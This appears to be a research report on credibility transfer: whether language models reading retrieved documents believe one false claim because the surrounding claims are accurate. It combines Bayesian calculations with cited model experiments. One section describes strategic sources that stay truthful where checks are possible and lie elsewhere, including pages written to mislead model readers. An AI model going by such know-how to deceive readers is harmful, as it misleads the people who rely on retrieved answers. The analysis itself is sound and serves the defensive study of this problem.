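# Does a mostly accurate source get its one false claim believed? Source trust and claim trust in language models

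## The question, and what it means to trust a claim or a source

Language models often answer questions using documents supplied with the question, such as web pages, reports, records and search results. Few of these documents are entirely right or entirely wrong. The difficult case is a document that is accurate except for one claim, because the statements around that claim give a reader no reason to be suspicious.

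An invented hospital discharge note for a 74-year-old woman who broke her hip in a fall contains twenty statements. Nineteen are true and could be confirmed from the right records, including her age, the dates of her stay, the operation, the blood results and the dose of every drug she went home with. The twentieth, that she had stopped taking her blood thinner a week before the fall, is false. She took it every day, including the morning she fell, but a doctor misheard her daughter. Some weeks later, a physician asks a language model that has the note in its context whether the patient was on a blood thinner when she fell. The model answers that she was not, since she had stopped a week earlier. The answer matches the note but is wrong, and nothing in it indicates that the statement about the blood thinner is less reliable than the patient's age.

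Such a note usually reaches a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers a question from documents fetched and placed in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Lewis and colleagues with the term and describes two parts: a retriever, which searches a collection of text for passages relevant to the question, and a generator, the language model that writes an answer from the question and those passages. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the steps in advance, while in newer "agentic" systems the model chooses as it runs whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often. RAG exists because a model's knowledge stops growing when training ends and never included a hospital's private files. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) emphasises another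 advantage, that RAG makes the supporting documents explicit, so a reader can check the answer against them. For the blood thinner, that check shows that the model reproduced the note correctly, but not whether the note is right. These systems also generally cut long documents into chunks before indexing them, so a model may receive the false statement with four of the true statements around it, or with none.

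### The terms, and the two questions

A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false on its own, so the note contains twenty. A *source* is whoever or whatever makes the claims, such as a document, website, author or tool. Here the source is the note, but it could also be the doctor who wrote it or the hospital that issued it, and the choice affects how much history there is to judge by. A source's *track record* consists of its earlier or surrounding claims whose truth someone has checked, so the nineteen other statements don't count toward it until someone checks them. The *target claim* is the one false or unverifiable claim whose acceptance is at issue, here the one about the blood thinner.

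Belief in the target claim can have two bases. *Claim trust* is belief based on evidence for the statement itself, such as a pharmacy record or a clotting test on admission. *Source trust* is belief based on how reliable the reader thinks the source is. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, makes the same distinction between what to believe and who to believe. It adds that a reliable informant needs competence and benevolence, and that both vary with topic and circumstance. For example, one may trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The hospital's staff have no motive to mislead anyone about the blood thinner, but they are less competent on this topic because they know a great deal about the operation they performed and little about what happened at the patient's home the week before she arrived.

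"Belief" in a language model is shorthand for something an experimenter can record, such as a probability the model reports or a statement it repeats as fact. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) also uses the word to describe a system's responses, without taking a position on whether the system has a mind.

*Credibility transfer* is a rise in belief in one claim caused by the accuracy of other claims from the same source. Credibility has transferred if the model would have doubted the blood-thinner statement on its own but accepts it because the other nineteen are right. Belief must rise above some baseline, and the accuracy of the other claims must cause the rise.

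Writers on misinformation call something similar "laundering". The German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering* compares disinformation with dirty money, which criminals put into the financial system, move through several banks to hide its origin, and turn into an asset that looks legitimate. In this comparison, the nineteen true statements are like the respectable bank. But laundering suggests intent, which the tired doctor lacked, and recent papers on AI use the word for other mechanisms. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), laundering happens when a memory system rewrites a tentative remark as firm fact and drops its source. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), "confidence laundering" is the trust that a weak analysis gains from polished formatting. Neither mechanism requires any surrounding claim to be true, so the plain term is safer.

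Credibility transfer raises two separate questions. The first is whether accuracy should transfer, meaning whether nineteen true statements give a reader good reason to believe the twentieth. The answer depends on why the source was right before, which a short probability calculation can make precise. It changes for a *strategic source*, one that tells the truth where it expects to be checked and lies where it does not. The second question is whether accuracy does transfer, meaning whether models believe the target claim more because the rest of the document is accurate. The two answers can differ, because a model might trust the claim more or less than the source's record warrants.

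### What anyone could have checked

Suppose the twentieth statement had been that metformin, a diabetes drug on the patient's list, is a blood thinner. This contradicts what a model trained on medical text has learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Such conflicts are convenient to study because the model's earlier answer supplies a baseline. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) first ask a model a question with a numeric answer. They then tell it that a named news site gives a figure between a third of the true value and three times that value, and record how far the model's answer moves. A model that keeps its correct answer about metformin is relying on what it learned about the drug, so its refusal is little evidence of how it would treat a statement about something it has learned nothing about.

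Suppose instead that the note gives the patient's weight as 62 kilograms, her height as 1.70 metres and her body mass index as 27. Dividing weight by the square of height gives 21.5. A model can do this calculation from the note alone, but the physician asked for a summary, and the model copies out 27. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar lapse. All six of its models criticised a source's statistics when they saw the claim alone and were told to review it. When the same claim appeared among four sources, an impossibly narrow confidence interval (the stated range of uncertainty around an estimate) moved the models towards the claim as strongly as a valid interval did. The copied 27 therefore doesn't show that the rest of the note earned the model's trust. Failure to do the calculation would explain the error equally well, and could also happen with a note full of errors.

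The blood-thinner statement cannot be checked in either way. It is an *unverifiable claim*, one that the reader or model cannot check with the knowledge and tools at hand. Medical knowledge cannot establish what one woman took on a particular morning, and the note contains no figures from which to work it out. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) studies such testimony, about "things no one in the conversation can verify". Whether a claim is unverifiable depends more on the situation than on the statement, though. A model with access to the pharmacy's refill records could at least look for contrary evidence.

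When nobody can check a claim, ignoring its source would be a mistake. Loi separates contexts of verification, such as a mathematical proof, from contexts of testimony. Information about the speaker is evidence in testimony, but the identity of someone presenting a proof adds nothing that inspecting the proof cannot supply. Human readers seem to follow roughly this policy. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) draws on research in which readers fall back on the source when they are not competent to judge the content. Credibility transfer is therefore most justified for unverifiable claims, but mistakes about those claims also last longest, because no one in the conversation can catch them.

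### Why a model might accept the claim anyway

Experimenters can plant a false statement in a hospital note and count how often a model repeats it, but the count doesn't show why. The model may repeat the statement because the surrounding claims are accurate, because of the source's name, because of the document's genre and style, or because it treats whatever is in its input as true by default. Only the first of these is credibility transfer, but all four are present together when a model reads a real discharge note.

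There is some evidence that human readers judge a claim partly by the other claims its source makes, but it is weaker than one might expect. In the third experiment of *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 416 people recruited online read short scenarios that did not mention the source's reliability. In one, a clinical nurse specialist recommends either an ordinary remedy for a severe cough, plenty to drink, or an odd one, Valium. The same nurse later claims that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. A comparison group read only the later claims. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants found the later claims 0.64 points more convincing after an ordinary first claim than after an odd one. Relative to the comparison group, however, an ordinary first claim raised ratings by only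 0.09 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.51), while an odd one lowered them by 0.56. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from trust lost after an implausible claim, and Collins and colleagues considered even that loss only suggestive. Without the comparison group, the gap could have been mistaken for evidence that sources gain trust by making sensible claims. The experiment also gave participants much less reason to trust the source than the discharge note does, because they had only one plausible remark to go on and no confirmation that it was true.

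A model might instead accept the blood-thinner statement because it appears on a hospital's letterhead and hospitals are generally reliable, without having weighed any of the other nineteen statements. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests something close to this by giving models a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and describing its source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma, Google's open-weight model, went along with the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. Claude's rate stayed between 2% and 3% when the stated reliability was 20% or 50% and reached 20.3% when it was 90%, while Qwen's stayed around 27% throughout. The models were only told these reliability figures and had not seen the source get anything right, so even Gemma's large increase was a response to how the source was described.

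The effect of a source's name also varies with the argument. Loi reports a preregistered study in which GPT-6 Sol scored identically worded arguments about national security at 0.359, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the name of the anti-war group CODEPINK and at 0.639 under that of the College Republicans. An argument about civil rights scored 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names. To rule out the effect of the name, an experimenter has to keep the name and the target claim constant and change only whether the surrounding statements are true.

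Genre and style are harder to control for. Discharge notes are terse, dated and full of numbers, and a model may have learned that text of this kind tends to be accurate. *Manufactured Confidence* tested one false claim, that a user called Alice had administrator rights, in seven framings. The models acted on how confidently the claim was phrased and paid little attention to its stated source. Two memory products turned a hedged version of the claim into a confident one every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. In the discharge note, "daughter thinks she may have stopped her blood thinner" and "blood thinner stopped seven days before admission" could both come from the same conversation, but a model would probably be more likely to act on the second. The nineteen neighbouring statements contribute to the note's clinical tone, and would do so equally if they were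 all false.

The last possibility is that the model believes its input unless something prompts doubt. Truth-default theory, from the psychology of deception, holds that people have this habit, and *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models judging honesty inherited the habit in a stronger form. Researchers disagree about how strong it is in people. Sperber and colleagues discuss experiments by Daniel Gilbert in which participants learned invented statements about Hopi words, each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. When other researchers repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter to the hearer, such as whether Patrick is a good father, participants no longer accepted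 them automatically.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) directly tests whether models accept claims by default. The model receives a single plainly untrustworthy source that contains an answer, along with a warning to judge the quality of sources, and the correct response is to abstain. Copying the answer cannot be credibility transfer, because the source has no credibility to transfer. So a model's acceptance of the blood-thinner statement is little evidence of credibility transfer until we know how the same model treats that statement on its own, or in a note whose other claims are visibly wrong.

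Guan's design comes closest to separating these causes. In a fictional village, two informants forecast the river's level each week, and a twenty-week log shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10. Guan alternates which name has the better record. Each informant then endorses the same explanation of some village event, such as a recurring fever, whose true cause the task never reveals. The target claim and the form of the prompt stay the same, so a consistent difference in belief suggests that the record caused it. But unlike a discharge note, the log prints every forecast beside the outcome. With the note, a model would first have to establish, or at least assume, that the nineteen statements are true before their accuracy could make the twentieth more believable.

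## When a record of true statements should raise belief in the next one

Suppose someone has done that work for the discharge note and confirmed nineteen of its twenty statements. Whether the twentieth now deserves more belief depends on what we can infer about the source from the other nineteen. In the simplest case, we can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation below is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

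A reader starts out thinking the note's author is equally likely to be careful, in which case 95% of the statements are true, or careless, in which case 50% are. The reader's belief in any single statement therefore starts at 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725. The probability of getting nineteen statements right in a row is 0.95¹⁹, about 0.38, for a careful author and 0.50¹⁹, about two in a million, for a careless one. After nineteen true statements, the odds are roughly 198,000 to 1 that the author is careful, and the reader's belief in the twentieth statement rises to about 0.95.

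Most of that rise comes early. One true statement takes belief to 0.79, and six take it to 0.94. Belief never rises above 0.95, because even the careful author gets one statement in twenty wrong. None of the nineteen statements concerns the blood thinner. They only remove doubt about the author, so a record can raise belief only to the extent that the reader was unsure of the source. A reader who had known from the start that the author was careful would have begun at 0.95 and stayed there.

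The calculation also takes four things for granted:

- The source's claims share a common cause of accuracy, such as one careful author.
- The checked claims are representative of the unchecked ones.
- The target claim lies within the same competence as the checked ones.
- The source did not choose which claims would be checked.

Each of these can fail for an ordinary document, and the last can fail badly enough to reverse the conclusion.

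### One author, or several

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source as a measuring instrument that either always reports the truth or is a randomizer, which gives positive reports with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. Because this hidden fact about the instrument is a common cause of all its reports, a report on one matter can be evidence about a report on another. For example, an archaeologist can decide whether to trust a dating technique on an undated object by testing it on objects whose dates a reliable stonemason has chiselled into them. If we set every unknown in the simplest version of the model to 0.5, a single report raises belief in a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75, and two successful trials on dated objects raise it further, to 0.9.

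Unlike a single instrument, a discharge note may combine several sources. Laboratory software may have filled in the blood results and pharmacy software the doses, while a doctor wrote from memory about the weeks before admission. Nineteen correct statements might then have come mostly from the software, and would be weak evidence that the doctor's account is accurate.

Average accuracy alone doesn't determine what a clean record implies about the next claim. If a hospital's notes each contained exactly one false statement among twenty, in a random place, its statements would be 95% accurate, just like the careful author's. But a reader who had confirmed that nineteen statements in a note were true could be certain that the twentieth was false. No real hospital works like this, but the example shows that the reader also needs to know whether errors come from a lasting trait of the source,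 occur independently, or make other errors less likely.

### What gets checked

Bovens and Hartmann's calibration uses known facts "roughly of the same nature" as the unknown one. This condition is hard to meet for text, because whatever makes a claim easy to check often makes it easy to get right. A reader can check the patient's age or the date of her operation against a record, but the doctor could have copied them from the same record. There was no record of what she took at home, so the doctor had to rely on a conversation. If the hospital's doctors are right 99% of the time about facts they copy and 75% of the time about facts they hear from relatives, and the reader knows this, the reader's belief in the blood-thinner statement should be 0.75 no matter how many copied facts turn out to be correct.

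The check may be weaker than it looks, because it may not be independent of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes how trying to establish from scratch that people can be trusted can become circular: to confirm what Alice said, I rely on Bill, and to confirm that Bill is trustworthy, I rely on Carly, who may in turn depend on Alice. Documents have the same problem. If the doctor copied a dose from the ward's drug chart, and the reader confirms the dose by looking at that chart, the agreement shows that the doctor copies accurately, but the chart could still be wrong.

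Bovens and Hartmann also found that another consistent but unchecked report can lower belief in a hypothesis. Suppose an instrument is probably unreliable and, if it is, tends to give positive reports. When it reports that one prediction of the hypothesis holds, belief in the hypothesis rises. When it reports that a second prediction holds, belief can fall, because an instrument that gives only positive results looks more and more like a randomizer. The effect also requires weak predictions, and it can be tiny. With one set of numbers that meets these conditions, belief goes from 0.500 to 0.506 after the first report, then down to 0.503 after the second. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a long run of confident, mutually consistent statements as confirmed.

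### How wide a competence is

Competence varies with the topic, so a record of true statements in one area may be only weak evidence of accuracy in another. According to Loi, an oncologist and a nutritionist have different standing on whether chemotherapy works because their positions give them access to different evidence.

That leaves open where one competence ends and the next begins. A reader could class the blood-thinner statement with things hospitals write down, where the record is long and good, or with things this doctor has heard from relatives by phone, where there may be no record at all. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. No general rule tells the reader which to choose, and a reader who insists on a perfect match will never learn anything from a record. We would need experiments to find out how broad a class language models use.

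### A source that knows what will be checked

The premise that the source did not choose what would be checked deserves more attention than the others, because a dishonest source has good reason to violate it. An early example is Hume's account in *Of Miracles* of Alexander, a second-century false prophet who began his career in Paphlagonia, where people had little means of exposing him. When his reputation reached Rome, people there had no good way to find out what had happened in Paphlagonia, and the emperor Marcus Aurelius relied on his prophecies for a military expedition. Hume argues that if Alexander had started in Athens, the philosophers there would have exposed him and spread the word across the empire.

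Alexander chose an audience that could not check his claims. A strategic source lies only in the claims its audience cannot check. A second original calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how a clean record should affect belief when such sources exist. Suppose a source is honest with probability 0.95 and strategic with probability 0.05. If it is honest, each of its statements is true 95% of the time. If it is strategic, all its checkable statements are true and the target claim is false. Before any checking, belief in the target claim is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

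The reader now confirms nineteen statements. An honest source has only a 38% chance of getting them all right, while a strategic source is certain to. The probability that the source is strategic therefore rises from 5% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.377), or about 12%. Belief in the remaining statement, the target claim, should fall from about 0.90 to 0.83, even though every statement the reader checked was true.

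The reason is that honest people make mistakes, so a spotless record is slight evidence that the source is strategic. In this model, a strategic source never errs on checkable matters, so a single harmless error among the nineteen would rule one out and raise belief in the target claim to 0.95. A cleverer deceiver would plant an error or two, which this model leaves out. The effect disappears if honest sources are always right about checkable matters, because both kinds of source would then have spotless records.

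The two calculations move belief in the next statement in opposite directions, and a real reader often has both doubts at once. The table's last column combines them by assuming that the source has a 0.05 probability of being strategic and is otherwise equally likely to be right 95% or 50% of the time.

| True statements confirmed | Careful or careless | Honest or strategic | All three possible |
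|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.903 | 0.689 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.900 | 0.741 |
| 6 | 0.941 | 0.887 | 0.825 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 0.834 | 0.743 |

With all three possibilities open, belief in the target claim rises over the first six confirmed statements, as the reader mostly learns that the source is not careless. After that, the reader has little left to learn about carelessness, and each further confirmed statement mainly makes the strategic explanation more likely. Belief then falls, and by the nineteenth statement it is back near its level after the first.

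How much this matters depends on how common strategic sources are. If one source in a thousand is strategic, rather than one in twenty, nineteen confirmed statements lower belief only from 0.949 to 0.947 in the honest-or-strategic case. The lower rate is probably more realistic for hospital notes, whose authors gain nothing by lying about a blood thinner. The rate is probably higher for anonymous web pages recommending supplements, particularly if the author knows that a language model will read the page and which facts the model can look up.

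Standard models of reliability have trouble representing this kind of source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, an unreliable source can only be random, so a reader who uses it can never conclude that someone is lying systematically. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* also counts treating unreliable sources as randomizers among the model's limitations. Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability, from always right, through random, to always wrong, so it can represent a consistent liar. But it still gives each source a single degree of reliability for everything it asserts, while the strategic source has two, one for checkable claims and another for the rest. Averaging them gives a high number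 that is accurate for the document as a whole but doesn't help the reader judge the target claim.

### Where trust starts

These numbers all start from a prior, the belief a reader has before seeing any record. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the prior should be, and the choice affects how much evidence a record has to provide.

Hume thought that testimony had no authority of its own. We rely on witnesses only because we have found that facts usually match their reports, as we rely on any other regularity. He thought we should hesitate when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. His contemporary Thomas Reid disagreed. He held that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth, which "is always uppermost, and is the natural issue of the mind" (quoted in Stand to Reason's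 *Are We Justified in Holding Beliefs Based on Testimony*), and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. In his view, children start out trusting without limit and learn caution by encountering deceit.

Their successors are called reductionists and non-reductionists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Reductionism has trouble explaining why a three-year-old seems entitled to believe a parent without having lived long enough to verify the parent's record, or why a traveller seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel. Non-reductionism appears to permit believing whatever a random blogger writes, as long as nothing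 about the post looks wrong. Some philosophers compromise by requiring positive reasons from adults but not from small children, or by requiring only weak reasons from the hearer provided that the speaker really is reliable.

A reader who shares Hume's view believes the blood-thinner statement almost entirely because the other nineteen were confirmed. A reader who shares Reid's view already believed it strongly before anyone checked anything, so the record can add very little. The two may end up equally confident, but only the first has transferred credibility from the other claims.

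The formal models have a counterpart to the reductionist's regress. In Merdes and colleagues' example, Anna reads on social media that an acquaintance thinks vaccines cause autism. She can't look up the acquaintance's reliability, so she must revise her opinion of the claim and of the acquaintance together, using what she already believes about both. This works well if Anna is right about vaccines, but if she is wrong, she will lower her trust in the people who could have corrected her. Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither model solves this "bootstrapping" problem. A record avoids some of the problem if its claims were checked against outside evidence, but not if the reader judged them by whether they sounded right.

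### When the claim itself is hard to believe

The calculations so far treat the twentieth statement as no more surprising than the others. Hume insisted that a surprising statement should be harder to believe, even from a trusted source. He reports that the Romans had a proverb, even during the lifetime of Cato, a statesman famous for his integrity: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." A source's good record has to be weighed against the evidence that the claim is false. The stronger of the two determines what to believe, and the difference between them determines how confidently to believe it.

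Suppose the note said the patient had run a marathon the week before her fall, and that one in a thousand 74-year-olds admitted with a broken hip has done so. Suppose also that the source affirms such a claim 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she ran the marathon is then about 2%, because false reports would outnumber true ones by roughly fifty to one.

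How much to believe a statement depends on the chance of that particular error, which may be far lower than the source's general error rate. This weakens Hume's proverb considerably. A source that is wrong 5% of the time can be wrong in many ways, and few of its errors would falsely report a marathon. If only one note in ten thousand does so, the same statement is about 90% likely to be true. This is why people reasonably believe a newspaper that prints a particular winning lottery number, although that number was extremely improbable beforehand.

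The blood-thinner statement does not benefit from this. "She stopped it" differs only slightly from "she never stopped it", and the question has only two answers, so a doctor who gets it wrong will make exactly this error. Patients do stop their medicines, so the statement is also not surprising enough to arouse suspicion. A plausible yes-or-no claim about something nobody recorded therefore gets the full benefit of the source's reputation without the protection that surprise or specificity would give.

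In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an incredible report also lowers trust in its source. For example, a reader might think a source is 80% likely to be reliable before it asserts something with a prior probability of 1%. If an unreliable source would have asserted it half the time, the reader's belief in the claim rises to about 8% and trust in the source falls to about 7%. Collins and colleagues' participants did something similar when they marked down a nurse's later claims after she recommended Valium for a cough.

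### Many likely truths and one likely error

Even a source that meets all four premises will usually produce a document with at least one error. If each of twenty statements is true with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is about 64%. A false claim in a mostly accurate document is therefore no sign that the author is careless or dishonest.

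Confirming nineteen of the statements reduces the 64% chance of an error to 5%, all of it on the one that remains. A reader who has confirmed none of them should believe each statement on its own but not the document as a whole. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes this predicament using the prefaces of academic books. An author has thought about each assertion in a new book and believes it, but also believes that the book contains mistakes, because readers and reviewers have corrected the author's earlier work. Makinson quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, whose preface takes responsibility for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Both attitudes look reasonable, but the author's beliefs cannot all be true, because a book in which every assertion is right contains no mistakes.

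Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the collection is not. He admitted that this has a "perhaps unwelcome" consequence, since the author would have to give up a belief to have a rational set, and no belief in the book stands out as the one to drop. Stating the beliefs as probabilities removes the contradiction, because a probability of 0.95 for each statement is consistent with 0.36 for all of them being true. The contradiction comes from rounding 0.95 up to acceptance and then joining the accepted statements. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) drew the related lesson that conjoining conclusions is an unreliable rule in uncertain inference.

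A language model that summarises the discharge note as twenty flat assertions does this same rounding and joining. Each sentence may be as well supported as the source allows, but the odds are still nearly two to one that the summary contains a mistake. High source trust doesn't show where the mistake is, so it can't replace claim trust when one particular statement matters.

### False in one thing, false in everything

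The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") is the reverse of credibility transfer. Under it, a court should disbelieve all of a witness's testimony once part of it has proved false. Its older defenders compared a witness caught lying on the stand with a convicted perjurer, whom courts did not allow to testify at all. They argued that if a conviction for lying disqualified someone, a lie that the jury had just discovered for itself should too.

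American courts gradually weakened this rule. The Maine court in *Parsons v. Huff* observed that the same witness may be "true as to one fact, false as to another". The jury therefore had to weigh each statement, because a fixed rule would settle whether to believe the testimony before anyone had heard it. In *Finley v. Hunt*, a Mississippi case from 1878, the trial judge had told jurors that a witness who testified falsely on any material matter was not entitled to credit on any other. Chalmers held that this instruction was an error. The maxim was "only an advisory suggestion to the jury", a warning to treat the rest of the testimony with caution.

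The sharpest criticism of the maxim comes from an asylum case. Henry Kadia said that the authorities in Cameroon had arrested and tortured him for his politics, and an immigration judge disbelieved him because of inconsistencies in his account. Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, sent the case back for a new hearing. Some of the inconsistencies were trivial. Kadia had dated one arrest January 8 in his testimony and January 28 in his written statement, more than four years after the event. The immigration judge also suspected forgery because a supporting affidavit and Kadia's own statement both misspelled "diehard" as "die heart", but that is a common variant in Cameroonian English. Posner called the maxim a "discredited doctrine" and faulted the judge for failing to separate material lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations. Witnesses often misspeak and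 misremember, and few trials would finish if each slip disqualified the whole testimony.

The careful-or-careless calculation supports him. An error is ten times as likely from the careless author as from the careful one. If eighteen statements are right and one is wrong, the odds still favour the careful author by about 10,000 to 1, and belief in the next statement stays at 0.95. The same error from an author with only one correct statement would lower belief to 0.57. An innocent mistake should therefore be weighed against everything the source has got right, and a long record can outweigh it.

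A lie is different, because it shows a willingness to deceive. Eighteen true statements do little to offset it, since a deceiver would have made them too. This is presumably why the maxim has survived in a weaker form. In *Li v. Holder*, a US appeals court held that immigration judges may use material inconsistencies in one part of an asylum seeker's story as grounds for disbelieving another part, provided the evidence supports that inference. A reader of documents can rarely tell from a false statement whether its author was lying. The patient's daughter could easily show that the discharge note was wrong about the blood thinner, but she could not tell from the text whether anyone had meant to mislead.

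### When to ignore the source altogether

A system could ignore sources and judge every claim on its merits. Loi calls this the "Platonic" policy and thinks it is right only where inspection can settle the matter. For testimony, he prefers a "Liberal" policy, which lets a system use information about the source if it states its reasons and applies the same standards to everyone.

Such information includes whether a statement harms the speaker's own interests. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful may deserve more credence than a health campaigner who says the same, and a hospital note that records the hospital's own dosing error is more believable on that point than one that records a success. Loi requires that the speaker really made the statement, that the harm to the speaker's interests is real and relevant to reliability, and that the reader knows enough about the circumstances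 to judge it. An admission can also be a tactic, since strategic sources sometimes concede a small weakness to seem honest about everything else.

Loi thinks models need an explicit policy, partly because of an exploratory audit. Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Its stated reason was that his change of mind made the argument more credible. In another run, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position didn't fit her party. The model raised one rating and lowered the other because the position was unexpected, without stating a rule for telling the cases apart. The audit presented the names one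 after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones, and Loi treats the result as a hypothesis.

Most documents mix the two kinds of claim, and Loi proposes separating them. A system should check whatever it can inspect, regardless of who wrote it, rely on the source only for the parts that depend on testimony, and show how it treated each part. For the discharge note, that means calculating the body mass index from the height and weight, however good the hospital's reputation, and treating the blood-thinner statement as the report of a doctor who was not there. The nineteen correct statements bear on the doctor's report to the extent that the doctor wrote them and they resemble it, but not on the arithmetic.

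The distinction is less clean in practice than Loi's examples suggest. Someone may be able to verify a claim but not have done so, because checking takes time that a busy reader may prefer to spend elsewhere. Source trust is a reasonable guide to which claims to check first. But until someone calculates it from height and weight, a body mass index of 27 is also testimony, and a model that copies it into a summary is relying on the hospital's figure.

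## How far models extend a track record

A reader who knows a source has been right about one subject still has to decide which other subjects that record applies to. Guan's third study measures how language models make this decision, using two forecasters in a fictional village, Harrow. A twenty-week log shows that one forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10. Each forecast answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot, so the second forecaster did about as well as chance.

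The model then reads about an event in the village and rates how likely an explanation for it is to be true, from 0 to 100. There are eight events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. For example, the Hale family's hens have stopped laying, either because a fox has been coming to the yard at night or because the spirit of the old henwife is unsettling them. In separate prompts, the stronger forecaster, the weaker forecaster or nobody endorses the explanation.

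The measure is *D* = *C*(strong) − *C*(weak), where *C* is the model's rating of the same explanation when the stronger or weaker forecaster endorses it. If a model rates the fox at 65 when the stronger forecaster proposes it and at 45 when the weaker one does, *D* is 20. Someone asserts the claim in both cases, so *D* largely cancels any effect of assertion alone. That effect can be considerable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the open-weight models Gemma and Qwen moved towards a multiple-choice answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time, which should have moved them away from it.

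| Model | *D*, new river forecasts | *D*, natural causes | Rating of spiritual causes nobody endorses | *D*, spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

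### From the river to the henhouse

All six models used the record when the new claim was another river forecast. For an event that is as likely as not, the contrast should be about 36 points, according to a rough calculation original to this report. The calculation assumes that every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, so a forecaster who has been right *k* times out of *n* has an expected accuracy of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next forecast. That is 86% (19/22) for the stronger forecaster and 50% (11/22) for the weaker one.

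Sonnet came close to this figure and Qwen went a little above it, while GPT-5 and Llama fell well short. Falling short may not be a mistake, because a reader who expected village forecasters to do no better than chance, as firmly as if each had already got 10 out of 20 right, would arrive at 20 points. GPT-5 also misread the log, which could also explain its result. When Guan asked how often the stronger forecaster had been right, GPT-5's answers averaged 14.25 instead of 18. With that count, the same formula gives a contrast of 19 points, almost exactly what GPT-5 showed, though the match could be a coincidence.

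The claims about natural causes are the more important test, because nobody can check them and they have little to do with the river. Five of the six models still believed the stronger forecaster more, by 18 to 30 points. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the forecaster's record as much weight for claims about fevers and hens as for claims about the river. Sonnet and Qwen gave it about half as much weight, and Llama gave it almost none.

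The record probably didn't deserve so much weight here, because predicting whether a ford will flood takes different knowledge from working out why hens have stopped laying. Still, the stronger forecaster's record may show general good sense. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to use the log. It contained only a description of the village, twenty weeks of forecasts and a claim by one of the forecasters, so a model could reasonably infer that the log was meant to be used.

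An additional run tested other claims about the river and claims about the real world. Five models rated eleven further claims about the river, such as that the village upstream flooded last autumn. Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen rated these 19 to 25 points higher for the stronger forecaster, and GPT-5 rated them 13 points higher. Llama's difference was −1.4 points, so it applied the record to further forecasts but not to other facts about the river. Ratings of established scientific claims about the real world, such as that the moon causes tides, were already 82 to 89 and barely changed. Oddly, DeepSeek rated real-world religious claims, such as that God answers prayer, 31.5 points higher when the stronger river forecaster endorsed them. This could be noise, since there were only six such claims and one response per prompt.

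### Why spirits get so little benefit

The track record barely raised the models' ratings of spiritual explanations. The simplest reason would be that the models found these explanations so unlikely that no endorsement could help. Guan had planned to keep only explanations with initial ratings between 20 and 80. The spiritual ones started far below 20, but Guan kept them because the comparison depended on them.

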